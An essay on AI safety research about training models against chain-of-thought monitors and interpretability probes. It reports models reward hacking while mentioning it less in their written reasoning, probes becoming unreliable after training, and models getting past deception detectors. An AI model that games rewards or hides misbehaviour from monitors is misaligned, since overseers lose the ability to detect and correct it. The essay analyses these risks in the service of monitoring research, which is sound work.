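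Google later did something similar by accident in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

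These figures measure different things, but a rough calculation can combine them. If 26% more suspicious features meant 26% more hacks, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the 126, a fall of only a tenth, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. On that assumption, most of the 61% drop came from the model writing less about each hack it mentioned.

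In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote. This does not establish that the penalty also caused the extra hacking, because ordinary training on imperfect tests can increase hacking too. The model still mentioned 63.6% of its hacks at the end, so a monitor could have caught most of them, but it could no longer show whether hacking was going up or down.

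Anthropic and OpenAI have had accidents similar to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to training signals. At OpenAI, a grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. An overall score for how easy the reasoning is to monitor might not reveal the damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that a model could learn to omit one rare topic, such as a misaligned goal, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely.

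The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies prefer not to train written reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. This helps but may not be enough, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that training only on outputs can also make the reasoning less informative. A model trained to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because the reasoning comes before the answer, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces both. The paper proposes two mitigations that improve the trade-off.

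### What carries over to activations

The Gemini run shows that penalizing a report can change the report without reducing the behaviour. The same can happen with probes, but it is much less clear how quickly or how completely.

A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but the shortcut must still be present in its activations, because they carry the whole computation. Any one tool reads only part of the activations, though another tool may find what the first one misses. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it. So activations might reveal a shortcut that the text does not mention. But a probe that works well as a detector could still fail once a company trains a model against it.

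In some ways activations are more fragile than words. A probe's direction has meaning only because of the examples used to fit it, while words have meanings that the model learned from human writing. If the model's encoding shifts, the probe can fail even though nothing has hidden the information. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) discusses a case from the *Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by the research group FAR.AI. After ordinary training on a coding task, with no penalty from any detector, the AUROC of deception probes from outside that task fell from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than guessing.

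Developers usually train written reasoning by reinforcement learning, where the model makes attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. A probe is a simple function of the activations, so gradient descent can calculate how each activation should change to improve the probe's score. This more precise pressure could make the probe unreliable faster than a penalty on text would make the text unreliable.

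Even for written reasoning, the result may vary between models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote while reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) says that Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's, so they might respond more strongly to a penalty on the text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. If written reasoning becomes less informative as models improve, tools that read activations will matter more, and so will the question of whether to train on them.

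### Goodfire's case for intentional design

The interpretability company Goodfire wants to use such tools during training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath argues that developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, without seeing what each example teaches. Intentional design would show them what the model is about to learn and let them choose which parts to keep.

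One example is a text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate speech. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, the researchers use features from a sparse autoencoder and calculate a score for each feature k:

score(k) = average over t of aₖ(t) × (fₖ · g(t))

Here t runs over the words or word pieces in the text, aₖ(t) is how active the feature is at t, fₖ is the feature's direction, and g(t) is the gradient of the training loss there. The score estimates how strongly the example affects the feature, and a developer could use it to keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech.

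Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient works only briefly, because training still favours pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath concludes that a method should not work against gradient descent, and says that other algorithms can make the selection. So far, these methods have shaped only relatively simple behaviours.

Goodfire's main evidence that a probe can survive training comes from work on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A probe supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, but it reads a frozen copy of the model instead of the model in training. If y is the text that the model writes and q is the probe, the reward is

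q(z₀(y)) rather than q(z_θ(y))

where z₀ gives the frozen copy's activations on that text and z_θ gives those of the model in training. In the second version, changes to the weights θ could improve the reward while y stayed the same. In the first, only a change in the text can improve it.

Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. More surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. This is encouraging, but using a frozen copy makes the method rather like ordinary training on outputs with an unusual grader. It rewards text that the frozen copy represents as truthful, which can include false statements. People can catch these errors by looking up the facts, so hallucinations are a favourable test. A hidden goal would be much harder to check for without the probe.

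### The objection that training spoils the tool

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the best-known statement of the objection in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train a model on its final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the tool they use to examine that method. Developers use the tool to detect misbehavior. Training on its findings teaches the model to defeat it, so they lose the tool where they most need it. In February 2026, Benson's *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* applied this argument to Goodfire's plans.

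Training removes the bad behaviour that a tool can detect and leaves the rest, so whatever remains is harder to detect. The objection therefore does not depend on any intent to deceive. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. The damage is also hard to notice, because fewer alarms could mean either that the model behaves better or that the tool has become less reliable.

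Using a tool only for testing differs in degree from using it in training. If a company trains 20 models and discards those that a detector flags, the detector influences 20 decisions, whereas a detector in the training loop can influence every update to the weights. But a company that keeps fixing and retraining its model until it passes also selects for models that pass, though more slowly.

The objection is convincing as a warning about the obvious way to train on a probe, and Goodfire agrees that naive versions fail. But avoiding training on a tool doesn't guarantee that it stays reliable, since training only on outputs can also make both written reasoning and probes less reliable. A tool that nobody has trained on still needs checking after each round of training.

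### Conditional defences

In a passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), Neel Nanda questions why internals should be a special case, arguing that all training uses some imperfect proxy for what developers want, including a judge's opinion of the output. Whether internals are a worse proxy is an empirical question. They might also capture things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. This is a strong argument for doing the research, but not a reason to think today's probes are ready for use on leading models.

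Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the objection for language models unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every problematic thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely. The paper defends a different design, based on the human brain. People can feel rewarded just by believing that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system must in some sense read beliefs. On Byrnes's account, that reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change mainly when predictions succeed or fail. The reward therefore does not directly push beliefs into a form that the reward system cannot read.

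Byrnes soon added a correction that if the system happens to try a deceptive plan that does not trigger the alarm, the reward will make it more likely to try that plan again. Separating beliefs from desires removes the most direct pressure on the tool, but the reward can still reinforce deceptive plans that the tool misses. Language models also lack this separation. A commenter on the post suggested applying the reward only to the weights responsible for desires, but added that such weights may not exist.

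*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some proxies, although it calls the risk of hidden misbehaviour very dangerous. Its main condition is that developers decide in advance which tools to train on and which to keep for evaluation. It also suggests that training may be safer with strong and varied proxies, and that developers who detect misbehaviour should look for a targeted fix instead of simply penalising the detection. The *Obfuscation Atlas* gives some support to this middle position. As bigsnarfdude summarises it, training against a deception detector can produce an honest model, an openly deceptive one, or one that defeats the detector through its behaviour or its activations.

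Goodfire also proposes keeping some tools out of training and reserving them for testing. Tools used in training have to run on little compute, so Goodfire would use sparse autoencoders and similar methods for that. Testing happens less often and can use slower tools, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that investigate a network at length. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a leading model.

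The split only helps if the two groups of tools fail for different reasons. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be. Researchers could measure this by planting a known behaviour in a model, training against one tool and tracking how well the reserved tools still detect the behaviour. They would also need a copy trained for just as long without the tool, since probes can fail through ordinary training. If the reserved tools got much worse only in the model trained against the tool, keeping them out of training would have done very little to protect them.
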